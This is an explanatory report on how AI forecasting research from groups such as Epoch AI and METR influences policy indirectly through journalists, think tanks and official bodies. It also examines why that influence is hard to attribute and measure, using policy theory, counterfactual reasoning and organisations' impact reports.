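# How AI forecasting research influences policy indirectly, and how that influence is measured

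## AI forecasting research and how it reaches governments

AI forecasting research is published work that uses trend data, expert surveys, probability forecasts or scenarios to estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop. A few small organisations, most of them American nonprofits, produce a large share of it. Their staff count the chips in data centres, test new models, ask researchers when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and write narrative scenarios of how the next few years might go. Officials read some of this work directly and learn about some of it from newspapers, think-tank papers or official reports. The journalists, think tanks, advocacy groups and official bodies that carry the research to officials are called intermediaries. Influence is indirect when research affects policy through intermediaries and the researchers never ask officials for a particular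 decision.

### Four kinds of forecasting research

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, collects trend data, which are measurements of AI's inputs and outputs over enough years to show a direction. By its own account in *Making sense of AI*, it grew out of a volunteer project that began in 2021 and gathered information on hundreds of machine-learning models. The volunteers' 2022 paper on training compute did well, so they founded Epoch AI to continue the work. Its database now covers more than 3,200 models, the earliest from 1950, and anyone may reuse the data for free if they credit the source.

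Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make its predictions slightly better. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, named for the way computers store numbers with a movable decimal point. A total count of FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to measure speed.

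*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of AI's near future, gives training totals of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation, and a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would need about two months.

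Forecasters like training compute partly because outsiders can estimate it and partly because it has grown fairly steadily. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Extending that trend for three years gives a central estimate of 125 times the starting point, with an interval of 64 to 216 times. This range assumes that the trend continues. Epoch AI examined whether it can in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. According to its *2025 impact report* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch AI considered possible bottlenecks to the growth of computing, power and data, and judged that each could likely be overcome.

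METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), another nonprofit, tracks what AI models can do over time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete at a set rate, such as half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023.

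AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in AI about when they expect human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the median date was 2047, compared with 2061 in a survey published in 2018. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the date moved because respondents learned from recent progress or because they kept up an old habit of placing human-level AI some 15 to 25 years away. Question wording, the choice of respondents, and respondents' tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen also make such surveys less reliable.

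The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month, which lets researchers see whether individuals change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting?*, 2026). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts who answered both times raised their average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 slightly over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8.

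In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The panel's AGI is a system on sale to customers that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2047 date in the AI Impacts survey is for a different milestone, machines that outperform people at every task. An official who hears only that "experts say 2050" does not learn how AGI was defined, that the date is conditional, or that the median expert gave a 20% chance of no such agreement before 2100.

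Such forecasts can become outdated quickly. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

Scenarios are the form of AI forecasting research that least resembles ordinary statistics. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, describes the coming years as a story with two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aim to predict accurately and that they make no recommendations.

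These organisations build on one another's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts the results of METR's measurements. METR also worked with the institute on a pilot survey (METR, 2025), which asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration would be if AI came to match top researchers at AI research. The AI Futures Project uses Epoch AI's data, and the two wrote *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* with the website AI Digest to check forecasts that people had registered at the start of the year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, those forecasts were, in aggregate, about right on test scores, too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Because the organisations share work in this way, it is harder to tell which of them influenced a policymaker. For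 example, a senator who quotes one organisation's scenario may be repeating a compute estimate that came from another.

### Lobbying, and the groups that avoid it

Lobbying is contact with officials intended to win a particular law, rule or vote. US tax law defines it more narrowly, counting attempts to influence the actions of Congress, state legislatures and local councils, but not those of executive agencies or courts. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), an organisation with 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status may do some lobbying but may not make it a substantial part of its activities. This limit applies to Epoch AI, which has held the status in its own right since early 2025.

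By default, the IRS decides whether a charity's lobbying is substantial by weighing the circumstances of each case, including the time and money the charity gives to it. A charity that wants a firmer limit can choose a spending test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the allowance under this test as 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purpose, plus smaller percentages of spending above that. The allowance is capped at $1 million. A charity that exceeds its allowance pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that greatly exceeds it over four years can lose its exemption. Epoch AI spent about $5 million in 2025. If all of that counted as spending on its exempt purpose and it had chosen this test, it could have spent $400,000 on lobbying that year without penalty.

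The definition of a lobbying message gives researchers even more freedom. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats a message to a legislator as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. In one of the regulation's examples, a group is not lobbying when it writes a paper on a state's environmental problems, takes no position on any bill and gives the paper to a state legislator. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing is not lobbying either. A study may also support a bill without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and does not urge them to contact their representatives.

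Tax law also excludes many activities that most people would call lobbying. In another of the regulation's examples, a group sends a state agency detailed rules to adopt, which does not count as lobbying because an agency is not a legislature. The Lobbying Disclosure Act fills part of this gap. It requires lobbyists to register and report, and its terms, reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, extend to contacts with senior executive officials about regulations, executive orders and government policy. It exempts published material, testimony to congressional committees and written answers to an official's request for specific information. These exemptions cover much of what a forecasting group does in Washington.

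Epoch AI says on its website that it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies, and that it makes no policy recommendations. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch is not an AI policy think tank, although staff are free to give their personal opinions.

Both pages use the same example of what Epoch AI will do. Suppose a government plans a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and point out that the threshold must rise to keep that number small. A legislator who already wants to regulate only a few companies would then know to raise the threshold, and an explicit recommendation would seem to add little. Epoch AI's work can therefore matter to a decision despite its policy of non-advocacy, and the organisation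 is open about this. Sevilla writes that it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, "especially in government".

Other groups are more directly involved in policy. METR, for example, lists policy staff on its website and has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. It has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI.

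### The indirect routes

Research that nobody lobbies with can still reach a government in at least six ways.

- Journalists report it. Epoch AI runs a press service that aims to answer queries within a few hours, and *For press* offers comment on subjects as close to policy as export controls. An official who reads the resulting article gets the number inside the journalist's framing.
- Official bodies cite it in their reports. Epoch AI counts among its notable mentions of 2025 a Federal Reserve note on AI competition between advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*.
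- Other researchers reuse the data. The policy summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, from Stanford HAI (2025), contains a chart that credits Epoch AI. METR's *Why donate?* describes its time horizon work as central to other people's forecasts of when AI will transform society.
- Think tanks and advocacy groups take it up, and can add the request for action that the researchers left out. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, told Epoch AI that a KIRA report on Germany's computing strategy relied heavily on its data and informed conversations with senior policymakers.
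- Researchers brief officials or testify before committees. In 2025 Epoch AI's staff briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, congressional staff on Capitol Hill, and the British government's AI directorate.
- Staff take jobs in government and bring what they know with them. The departures that Sevilla described in *What is Epoch?* led elsewhere: one co-founder left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs.

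Briefings are the route most easily mistaken for lobbying, because researchers meet officials in person. The difference is whether the researcher asks for something, but outsiders rarely hear the conversation. Testimony, by contrast, is public, and the tax rules treat it based on its content. A charity that volunteers testimony against a pending bill is lobbying, according to another example in the eCFR text.

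Advocacy groups may lobby openly with a chart whose makers would not lobby themselves. The law does not hold the makers responsible for that. Later use in a public campaign can turn research into lobbying only if the research itself reflects a view on specific legislation. If an unrelated group runs the campaign, the authorities also need clear and convincing evidence that the two organisations cooperated. A graph of training compute that mentions no bill stays outside the rules, whoever uses it.

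### From a chart to a minister's speech

In a hypothetical case, a research group publishes a chart showing training compute growing fivefold a year. Eight months later, a minister warns in a speech that the computing power behind AI "doubles every five months", which is nearly the same rate. The table shows one way the figure could have reached the speech.

| Step | What happens | Public trace |
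|---|---|---|
| Publication | The group posts the chart and its data | A dated web page and a data file |
| News story | A reporter prints the chart and names the group | An article that a search for the group's name will find |
| Think-tank paper | An analyst converts the growth rate into a doubling time and cites the article | A footnote that leads to the newspaper and not to the group |
| Meeting | The analyst mentions the figure to a civil servant | None, or a line in a register of meetings |
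| Briefing note | The civil servant gives the minister the figure without a source | None, unless the government releases the note |
| Speech | The minister uses the figure | A transcript that names no source |

A search for the group's name leads only to the news story, while a search for the figure in the speech turns up several sources the minister could have used. Stanford HAI, for example, told policymakers in 2025 that the training compute of notable models was doubling about every five months. In this invented case the figure did come from the chart, but the public record is also consistent with the minister's office never having seen it. Nor does the record show whether the figure changed the minister's mind or only supported a position the minister already held. Somebody in government decided at the meeting, and again in the briefing note, that the number was worth passing on, and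 an investigator would need interviews or released documents to learn about those decisions.

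## What influence means and why it is hard to attribute

Finding the research group's chart in that invented briefing note would not show whether the government did anything differently because of it. For about fifty years, social scientists have studied how research affects policy, and they still disagree about what counts as an effect. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviewed their work and found little success so far in explaining how policymakers use science.

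### How ideas seep into policy

In the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss and two colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States. They asked whether the officials consciously used social science research to make decisions, and how. Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports that 11% said never. Another 22% said not consciously, but thought that research affected what they did. A further 10% said they used it all the time but could give no example, and 50% described general purposes such as keeping up with the field. Only 7% described a specific use. One of them, a federal official, said that data on the treatment of alcoholics had led the agency to put more emphasis on outpatient services.

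When the interviewers asked the officials to name a useful study, 72% did. But some took a title off the bookshelf, and many objected that they could not separate one study's contribution from everything else they knew.

Weiss explains these answers by two processes. In "knowledge creep", ideas from research mix with colleagues' opinions, television and experience until an official no longer knows where any of them came from. In "decision accretion", a policy takes shape without anybody deciding on it. For example, a local programme phones a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places, and a staff member improvises an answer. Three more cities ask the same thing, staff repeat the answer, and it becomes policy. Many of the officials did not think they made decisions. Federal staff said Congress made the real ones, state staff said they only passed the money on,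 and local staff said rules from above left them little to decide.

A forecast's influence is hard to trace when the people it influences don't cite it. For example, an official who has picked up the idea that AI improves exponentially, but not from any particular article, may treat a two-year-old risk assessment as out of date and order a new one. A civil servant who is asked which models count as "large" and answers with a training compute figure may set a precedent without noticing.

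Weiss had already argued that people mean several things by "using research". AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists seven models of research use. The right-hand column below extends each model to an AI forecast that contains no recommendations.

| Model | How research enters policy | What would happen to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | Basic research leads to applied research, then development, then application | Very little, because a forecast gives nobody a technology to develop |
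| Problem-solving | A decision is pending and research supplies the missing information | Officials use it if the decision turns on a number that it contains |
| Interactive | Researchers, journalists, politicians and interest groups pool what they know | It becomes one contribution among many |
| Political | People who have already taken sides use research as ammunition | Each side picks the forecast that suits it |
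| Tactical | An agency uses research for other ends, such as deflecting criticism | A ministry commissions a forecast to postpone a decision |
| Enlightenment | Concepts spread gradually through the informed public | Officials absorb the general idea and forget the figures and the source |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy both follow the concerns of the period | Forecasts and laws multiply together, whether or not one causes the other |

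People who ask whether a report "had an impact" usually have the problem-solving model in mind. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect research to influence policy this way often, because it requires many conditions to hold at the same time. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends partly on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive in time and not offend strong political interests. The clearest cases are formulas, such as the one that turns US census counts into seats in Congress, but the National Research Council treats these as exceptions. It estimates that programmes chosen for their evidence received less than 0.2% of American non-military discretionary spending in 2011. A forecast can meet Weiss's conditions when it answers a narrow enough question, such as how many developers a proposed compute threshold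 would cover.

Weiss believed that enlightenment was the most common way for social research to influence policy. Carrie Conaway, whose career has focused on connecting research and policy, quotes Weiss's earlier observation that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". Forecasts suit this route well because they describe a problem and leave the solution to others. But Weiss also warned that ideas which spread without supervision can be oversimplified or wrong, and that the result may be closer to "endarkenment". Forecasts are especially vulnerable to this, as when one is repeated only as "experts say 2050".

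The release of powerful products could have caused the increase in both AI forecasts and AI laws, so the fact that they increased together does not show that the forecasts influenced the laws (see the last row of the table).

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Most later scholars work with a shorter list. Use is instrumental when officials apply research directly to a decision, and conceptual when it changes how they understand a problem. It is symbolic when they cite research in support of a position they already hold. (The National Research Council calls this last kind "tactical" and keeps "symbolic" for collecting information with no intention of taking it seriously.)

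Policymakers could use the same forecast of training compute in three ways. A ministry might use it to set a threshold. A parliamentary committee might start to think that AI progress can be projected a few years ahead, and ask its next witness different questions. A minister who has already decided to build a national computing centre might quote the forecast in the announcement.

Symbolic use can still matter. The council argues that once one side cites evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore, and that over time both sides make more room for research.

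Real cases are much harder to sort into these categories. *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy* (Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann, 2025) summarises a 2004 survey in which government staff rated university research. About 40% called it at least moderately important for instrumental purposes, 60% for conceptual purposes and 52% for symbolic ones. The 40% is far above the 7% in Weiss's interviews, but the two studies used different samples and asked different questions. A survey respondent can rate research as "moderately important" without recalling an example, whereas Weiss's interviewers pressed for a particular finding and a particular decision. An organisation that asks the easier question will find many more signs of its own influence.

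### Kingdon and the window of opportunity

Officials have to notice a problem before research can help them with it. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes the policy agenda as the list of issues to which officials pay serious attention, and agenda-setting theory tries to explain how issues get onto that list. Adoption comes later, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as adopted only when officials select it over its competitors and make it formal policy.

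The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how ideas become policy in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three "streams" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for attention. The policy stream contains ideas and solutions developed by people inside and outside government. The political stream contains conditions such as the national mood and who holds office. The streams usually run separately, but occasionally a window of opportunity opens, and a "policy entrepreneur", someone who invests time and money in getting a change made, can attach a favoured solution to a problem that officials want to deal with.

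Timing matters because most opportunities to change policy pass before anyone uses them. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so people need to have solutions ready in advance.

A forecast enters this scheme mainly through the problem stream, as an indicator like the unemployment rate. Indicators attract officials' attention, but De Leo points out in *Data Matters…Sometimes* that organised interests compete to have their preferred statistic accepted as the measure of the problem. For AI, the possible indicators include compute growth, test scores, company revenue and experts' predicted dates for human-level AI, and these can suggest quite different degrees of urgency.

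If Kingdon is right, a forecast that recommends nothing depends on someone else to propose a policy. A partial exception is that a forecaster's unit of measurement can become part of the policy, as training compute does in a compute threshold. Timing also matters, since the same report might have almost no influence in a quiet year and a great deal in the month after an AI accident.

Kingdon's framework is popular but loose. DeLeo and colleagues found that 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 cited it, but only 334 set out to apply it. They also quote a criticism from an earlier review that analysts share the framework's vocabulary but not its definitions. An analyst who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find a policy window that came before it. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for a forecast's influence than for establishing that there was any.

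### Influence as a difference

None of these theories gives the size of an effect. For that, one needs a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the research not been published:

**Influence = (chance of the outcome with the research) − (chance of the outcome without it)**

Weiss noted that many scholars counted research as used only if the decision would have been different without it, and that examples in policymaking became even rarer under this test.

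In an invented example, a report raises the chance that a government adopts a certain rule from 30% to 33%. Its influence is 3 percentage points. If the government then adopts the rule, the report's authors may be tempted to take credit for it. But in 100 governments like this one, 33 would adopt the rule with the report and 30 would have done so anyway. The report made the difference in 3 cases out of 33, or about 9%. (This assumes that the report never puts a government off a rule that it would otherwise have adopted.)

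Now suppose that a rival group would have published the same finding six months later. The 30% figure no longer describes the world without the report, because officials would still have learned of the finding, only later. If the government votes within those six months, the rival's paper would have come too late to affect the vote, so the report's influence is still 3 points. If it votes afterwards, the rival's paper would have had the same effect, so the report's influence on the vote is zero. With a one-in-four chance of an early vote, the report's expected influence is 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 points.

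If the government can act at any time, rather than at a fixed vote, the report might instead lead it to adopt the rule sooner. In the 3% of cases where the finding is decisive, the rule arrives up to six months earlier, an average of at most five or six days across all cases. The report may still be worth funding if the rule is important enough.

Counting citations would not reveal any of this. Here are four more invented reports, each on a different proposed rule.

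| What happens to the report | Policy citations | Chance of the rule without it | Chance with it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials read it while they are still undecided | 20 | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Officials have made up their minds and cite it as support | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Opponents cite it to argue that the rule will soon be obsolete | 20 | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| An adviser reads it privately and repeats its argument | 0 | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

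A database of policy citations would give the first three reports the same score and omit the fourth. Someone who read all the citing documents could identify the third report, because its citations come from opponents of the rule. The first two would still be hard to tell apart, because officials who have already decided have an incentive to write as though the evidence persuaded them.

### Obstacles to attribution

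Attribution means establishing how much of an outcome is due to a particular piece of research. Haunschild and colleagues note that policy changes usually have many causes and involve many people, which makes credit hard to divide. For example, a government might adopt a rule only if it has seen both an alarming forecast and a public scandal. The rule fails if either is missing, so the formula gives each an influence of 100 points, for a total of 200. If either one would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, so each scores zero even though the rule would not exist if both were missing. The formula correctly measures the effect of removing one factor, but the results cannot be added up into shares of credit.

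Delay makes the causes harder to identify. Enlightenment can take years, during which ministers leave office and new AI models appear. A forecast's general idea also tends to last longer than its numbers, so an official may act in 2026 on an impression formed in 2022 from an estimate its authors have since replaced. A study covering only the months after publication would miss this influence, while one covering several years would find many other possible explanations for what happened.

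Officials read reports on trains, hear about them from friends and skim charts on social media, which leaves little evidence for an investigator to find. Interviews are of limited help, because officials may not know where their information came from. One told Weiss's team that it was very difficult "to sort out where I got this information".

Policymakers sometimes cite research only after they have made a decision. About 15% of Weiss's respondents mentioned looking for research to back up their arguments, often when they needed money from a legislature. Higham, Buarque and Baisden (2025), in *Evidence-Based Policymaking and Public Management*, describe the worst version of this as "policy-based evidence-making", in which officials select research to justify a change they want for political reasons. A published policy document will usually not show whether the research came before the decision.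 An investigator would need earlier drafts, or a witness who remembers when the reference was added.

Influence is also hard to attribute because officials who want to know how fast AI is growing can turn to companies, consultants, universities and their own staff. If one forecasting group had never existed, they would probably have found a figure elsewhere. But some apparent substitutes depend on that group's work, so to judge how replaceable it is, one has to know where the other sources get their numbers. For example, without Epoch AI's data, the chart in Stanford's AI Index might not have been available as an alternative.

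Research can also push policy in a direction that the researchers would not want. A group might forecast rapid progress hoping that governments will prepare for the risks, and a government might respond by speeding up its own AI programme for fear of falling behind. A forecast of slow progress might lead officials to drop a precaution they later need. Organisations that make no recommendations have no official position on what governments should do, so they have no agreed basis for calling such an effect a success or a failure. The formula can still give the effect's size and direction.

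### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a study of past events, a published forecast can affect whether it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, with the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, a forecast that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year might encourage investors to pay for the data centres that such growth requires. Some people explain Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, in the same way. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of an accident leads people to take precautions that prevent it.

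Suppose that a certain kind of AI accident has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that for every 10 percentage points in a published forecast, the government takes precautions that cut the true chance by 5 points. If a group publishes its honest estimate of 60%, the true chance falls to 30%. Over many such forecasts, only 30% of the accidents would happen, and the group would seem to exaggerate danger because its track record would count the 30-point reduction it caused as forecasting error.

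The group could try to account for officials' reaction. If the published forecast is *f*, the true chance after publication is 60 − 0.5*f*. The forecast is correct if *f* = 60 − 0.5*f*, which gives *f* = 40, so if the group published 40%, the chance of an accident would be 40%. But to find that number, the group would need to know how strongly officials respond to its forecasts, which nobody has managed to measure. A 40% forecast would also prompt weaker precautions than the 60% warning and leave a higher chance of an accident.

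With a self-fulfilling forecast, the bias is reversed, because the forecast's influence is counted as accuracy. Someone judging a forecasting group by its track record should therefore ask whether anyone with the power to change the outcome was paying attention to its forecasts.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating conditions, for instance "60% if governments introduce no new safeguards". This makes the claim clearer, and it is not proved wrong if officials then introduce safeguards. But in that case it also cannot be checked, because the condition no longer holds.

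### Whether influence this diffuse can be measured

Weiss ends her 1980 article by saying that social science can have pervasive, "if ultimately unmeasurable", effects when it becomes part of how officials see the world. There are good reasons to believe her. Officials often cannot say where their ideas came from, and may not be able to say when they made a decision. Nobody can observe what they would have decided without the research. Comparing many decisions statistically is also impractical. Suppose a forecasting report raised the chance of a particular decision from 30% to 33%. To detect that rise under the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real effect), a researcher would need about 3,800 decisions made with such a report and another 3,800 made without one, and no government makes that many comparable decisions about AI.

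Nobody is likely to produce a defensible figure for the share of AI policy that is due to forecasting research, but researchers can still learn something about narrower questions. They can give a forecast to randomly chosen legislators, then compare those legislators' beliefs with the beliefs of legislators who didn't receive it. This works even if none of the recipients remembers reading the forecast. To study a single decision, an investigator can use process tracing, which means looking for the evidence that influence would have left at each step between the forecast and the decision.

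The first invented report shows how much such traces can change the estimate. Before any investigation, the chance that the report had made the difference to the rule was 3 in 33, or odds of 1 to 10. Suppose released documents show that a minister who had opposed the rule changed sides a few days after reading the report. If such documents are five times as likely to turn up when the report made the difference as when it did not, the odds rise to 5 to 10. The chance is then one in three, which is well short of proof but much higher than the original 9%. If the documents showed instead that a firm majority had committed to the rule before publication, the chance would fall almost to zero. The factor of five is a judgement, and another investigator might choose three or ten, but they would be disagreeing about a specific number.

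This reply works best for instrumental use, where there is a decision to examine. It works much less well for slow conceptual change, which may happen over years and across hundreds of people. Weiss came to believe that such effects were substantial, largely because so many officials had a strong sense that research mattered to them. They may have been right, but people can be wrong about what shaped their views, and an effect that leaves no evidence could as easily be small as large. A forecasting organisation that finds few examples of its own influence therefore cannot assume that it has more influence that is too diffuse to detect.

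## Impact reports, testimonials and surveys of officials

A search for examples of influence usually starts with the organisations themselves, because their staff know who has called, cited or thanked them. Epoch AI publishes an impact report each year, and think tanks and international bodies publish similar accounts. These documents provide useful leads but are poor measurements of influence, because most of their figures describe reach and many of them are also used to raise donations.

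### Epoch AI's figures for 2025

For 2025, Epoch AI counts 107 "notable mentions in media & reports", 987,000 active users of its website and 6,700 other sites that link to it. It names four of the mentions and prints ten testimonials from an "impact survey". The table labels these items as reach, reuse by intermediaries, use by public bodies or effects on decisions. Reuse by intermediaries has its own label because intermediaries may never pass the research on to officials.

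| Item | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 987,000 website users | People visited the site | Reach |
| 6,700 linking sites | Other sites pointed readers to it | Reach |
| 107 notable mentions | Journalists and report writers referred to the work | Reach, with an unknown share of use |
| Federal Reserve note | A central bank author charted the data | Use |
| International Energy Agency report | An intergovernmental body cited the work | Use |
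| Citation in *AI 2027* | Other forecasters built on the data | Reuse by an intermediary |
| KIRA Center testimonial | A think tank's report informed talks with senior German policymakers | Reuse by an intermediary, possibly use |
| Coefficient Giving testimonial | Estimates fed into a funder's grant strategy | Possible effect on a funder's decisions |
| Google DeepMind testimonial | A method helped the company assess its own models | Possible effect on a company's decisions |
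| Seven other testimonials | Researchers cited, taught from or calculated with the data | Reuse by intermediaries |

None of these items is a government decision that changed because of Epoch AI. The two testimonials that mention decisions come from a grantmaker and a company. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, which funds much AI policy research, says Epoch AI's reports often supply numbers for an analysis of when advanced AI will arrive, which informs the funder's grants. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind describes using a method for comparing models that have taken different tests. Either might later affect public policy through the groups that receive the grants or the models the company releases.

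The reach figures could all rise without any official giving the work more attention. A count of website users does not distinguish a minister's adviser from a student, and it may count the adviser twice if they use both a phone and a laptop.

Even the direction of change can be unclear. Epoch AI says that its notable mentions doubled from 2024 to 2025, which implies about 50 in 2024. But its *2024 Impact Report* gave that year's total as "200+", which would mean that mentions fell by nearly half. The other growth rates fit the earlier figures. For example, website users rose from 229,000 to 987,000, the 4.3-fold increase that Epoch AI states. Epoch AI may have recounted the 2024 mentions using a stricter definition of "notable", but neither report defines the word.

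### What the official citations show

The Federal Reserve citation is stronger evidence, because anyone can read the document and see how its author used the data. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compares the United States with China and other large economies on infrastructure, investment and adoption. Epoch AI is one of three sources for a single figure, alongside the Tony Blair Institute and the research firm Omdia. Epoch AI's data put 74% of AI supercomputer capacity in the United States, 14% in China and 4.8% in the European Union.

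Without Epoch AI's data, Haag would probably have relied more on the Top500 list of supercomputers, the usual measure of national computing power. Haag warns in an appendix that China stopped reporting to the list in 2023, so Epoch AI's data seems to have improved the evidence in the note. The conclusion would probably have been the same without it, because American leads in data centres and private investment also support that conclusion, and the note contains no policy proposals.

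The supercomputer data cover only an estimated 10–20% of existing global capacity. Haag says so in the notes to the figure, but the main text presents the 74% as a share of "global high-end AI compute". An official who skips the notes will think the 74% is more certain than it is.

In July 2026 another note from the Federal Reserve (2026) credited Epoch AI for a chart of falling chip costs. This repeated use suggests that its staff find the data reliable and convenient, which a single citation could not show.

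The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a less direct interest in AI forecasts. Its *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* charts the training compute of notable models from 2014 to 2024 in a passage on how AI became so capable. The agency then says that AI's energy demand will depend partly on how quickly and widely people adopt AI. The chart gives background on that demand but is not enough to predict it.

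### Claims that outrun their examples

Epoch AI has become more careful in describing its influence. Its *2023 Impact Report* opens by saying that the organisation "had a direct impact on government policies", but names no policy that changed. The examples it gives are consultations with the British technology department and the European Commission's research centre, a British government paper that discusses Epoch AI's work, and evidence that Epoch AI sent to a House of Lords inquiry. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that its study of the limits to AI scaling was already helping governments plan infrastructure, but did not name any of those governments. The 2025 report presents its list of citations as showing influence "in the AI discourse", a claim that the examples support.

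GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) studies policy and publishes some forecasts, including one of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mostly lists papers, events, staff and training programmes, and does not credit any law or rule to GovAI's research. It does describe people in influential positions, including staff lent to the British technology department and the OECD, and GovAI's policy director, Markus Anderljung, who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act.

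A vice-chair can affect a text more directly than the author of a paper, but the position alone does not show which clauses another vice-chair would have written differently. Anderljung also gave Epoch AI a testimonial, saying it is among the organisations he cites most often. The drafting of the code is therefore a good place to look for Epoch AI's indirect influence, although neither organisation claims any there.

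The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that recommends policies, makes the boldest claims. In its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), IAPS says that the US government's AI Action Plan reflects IAPS recommendations on research priorities and on location verification, which means checking where exported chips end up, and that two bills, the Chip Security Act and Stop Stealing Our Chips, incorporate its research. These claims concern specific passages in public documents, so an outsider can test them by comparing dates and drafts and checking who else had proposed the same thing. If several groups had, the match between IAPS's papers and the bills would be weak evidence of whose work the drafters had read.

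IAPS can make such claims partly because it produces recommendations, which can reappear in a bill in recognisable form. A forecast may change how legislators see a problem without leaving any text in the bill that can be traced to it. A donor who compared annual reports would therefore tend to credit advocates with more influence than forecasters, even if both had affected the law equally.

### The OECD's list of citations

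The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI policy observatory and publishes a list of official documents that refer to its work. The list has 15 entries from 2020 to 2026. Each includes a quotation, so the list is easier to check than a bare total such as 107.

At least five of the entries do not show an independent body choosing to cite the OECD. Three describe joint work with the European Commission. One is the OECD's own report on Korea, which the Korean government commissioned, and another is an invitation to the Council of Europe to attend an OECD meeting.

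In some of its comments, the OECD also claims more than the quotations support. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, included a footnote with the web address of an OECD document on the definition of AI. The OECD says the Service cited the definition as "the primary international reference framework" for Congress's deliberations on AI regulation.

One entry does show an effect on a decision. In December 2023 the Council of the European Union announced the political agreement on the AI Act, and said that the compromise "aligns the definition with the approach proposed by the OECD". The Council named the source, the wording and the reason, which was to distinguish AI from simpler software. No figure in Epoch AI's report is such direct evidence of influence. But many EU governments are OECD members, and ministers from member countries approve the OECD's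 text on AI, so the EU was partly adopting wording that its own governments had helped to write. It was also adopting a definition, which legislators need more than they need a forecast.

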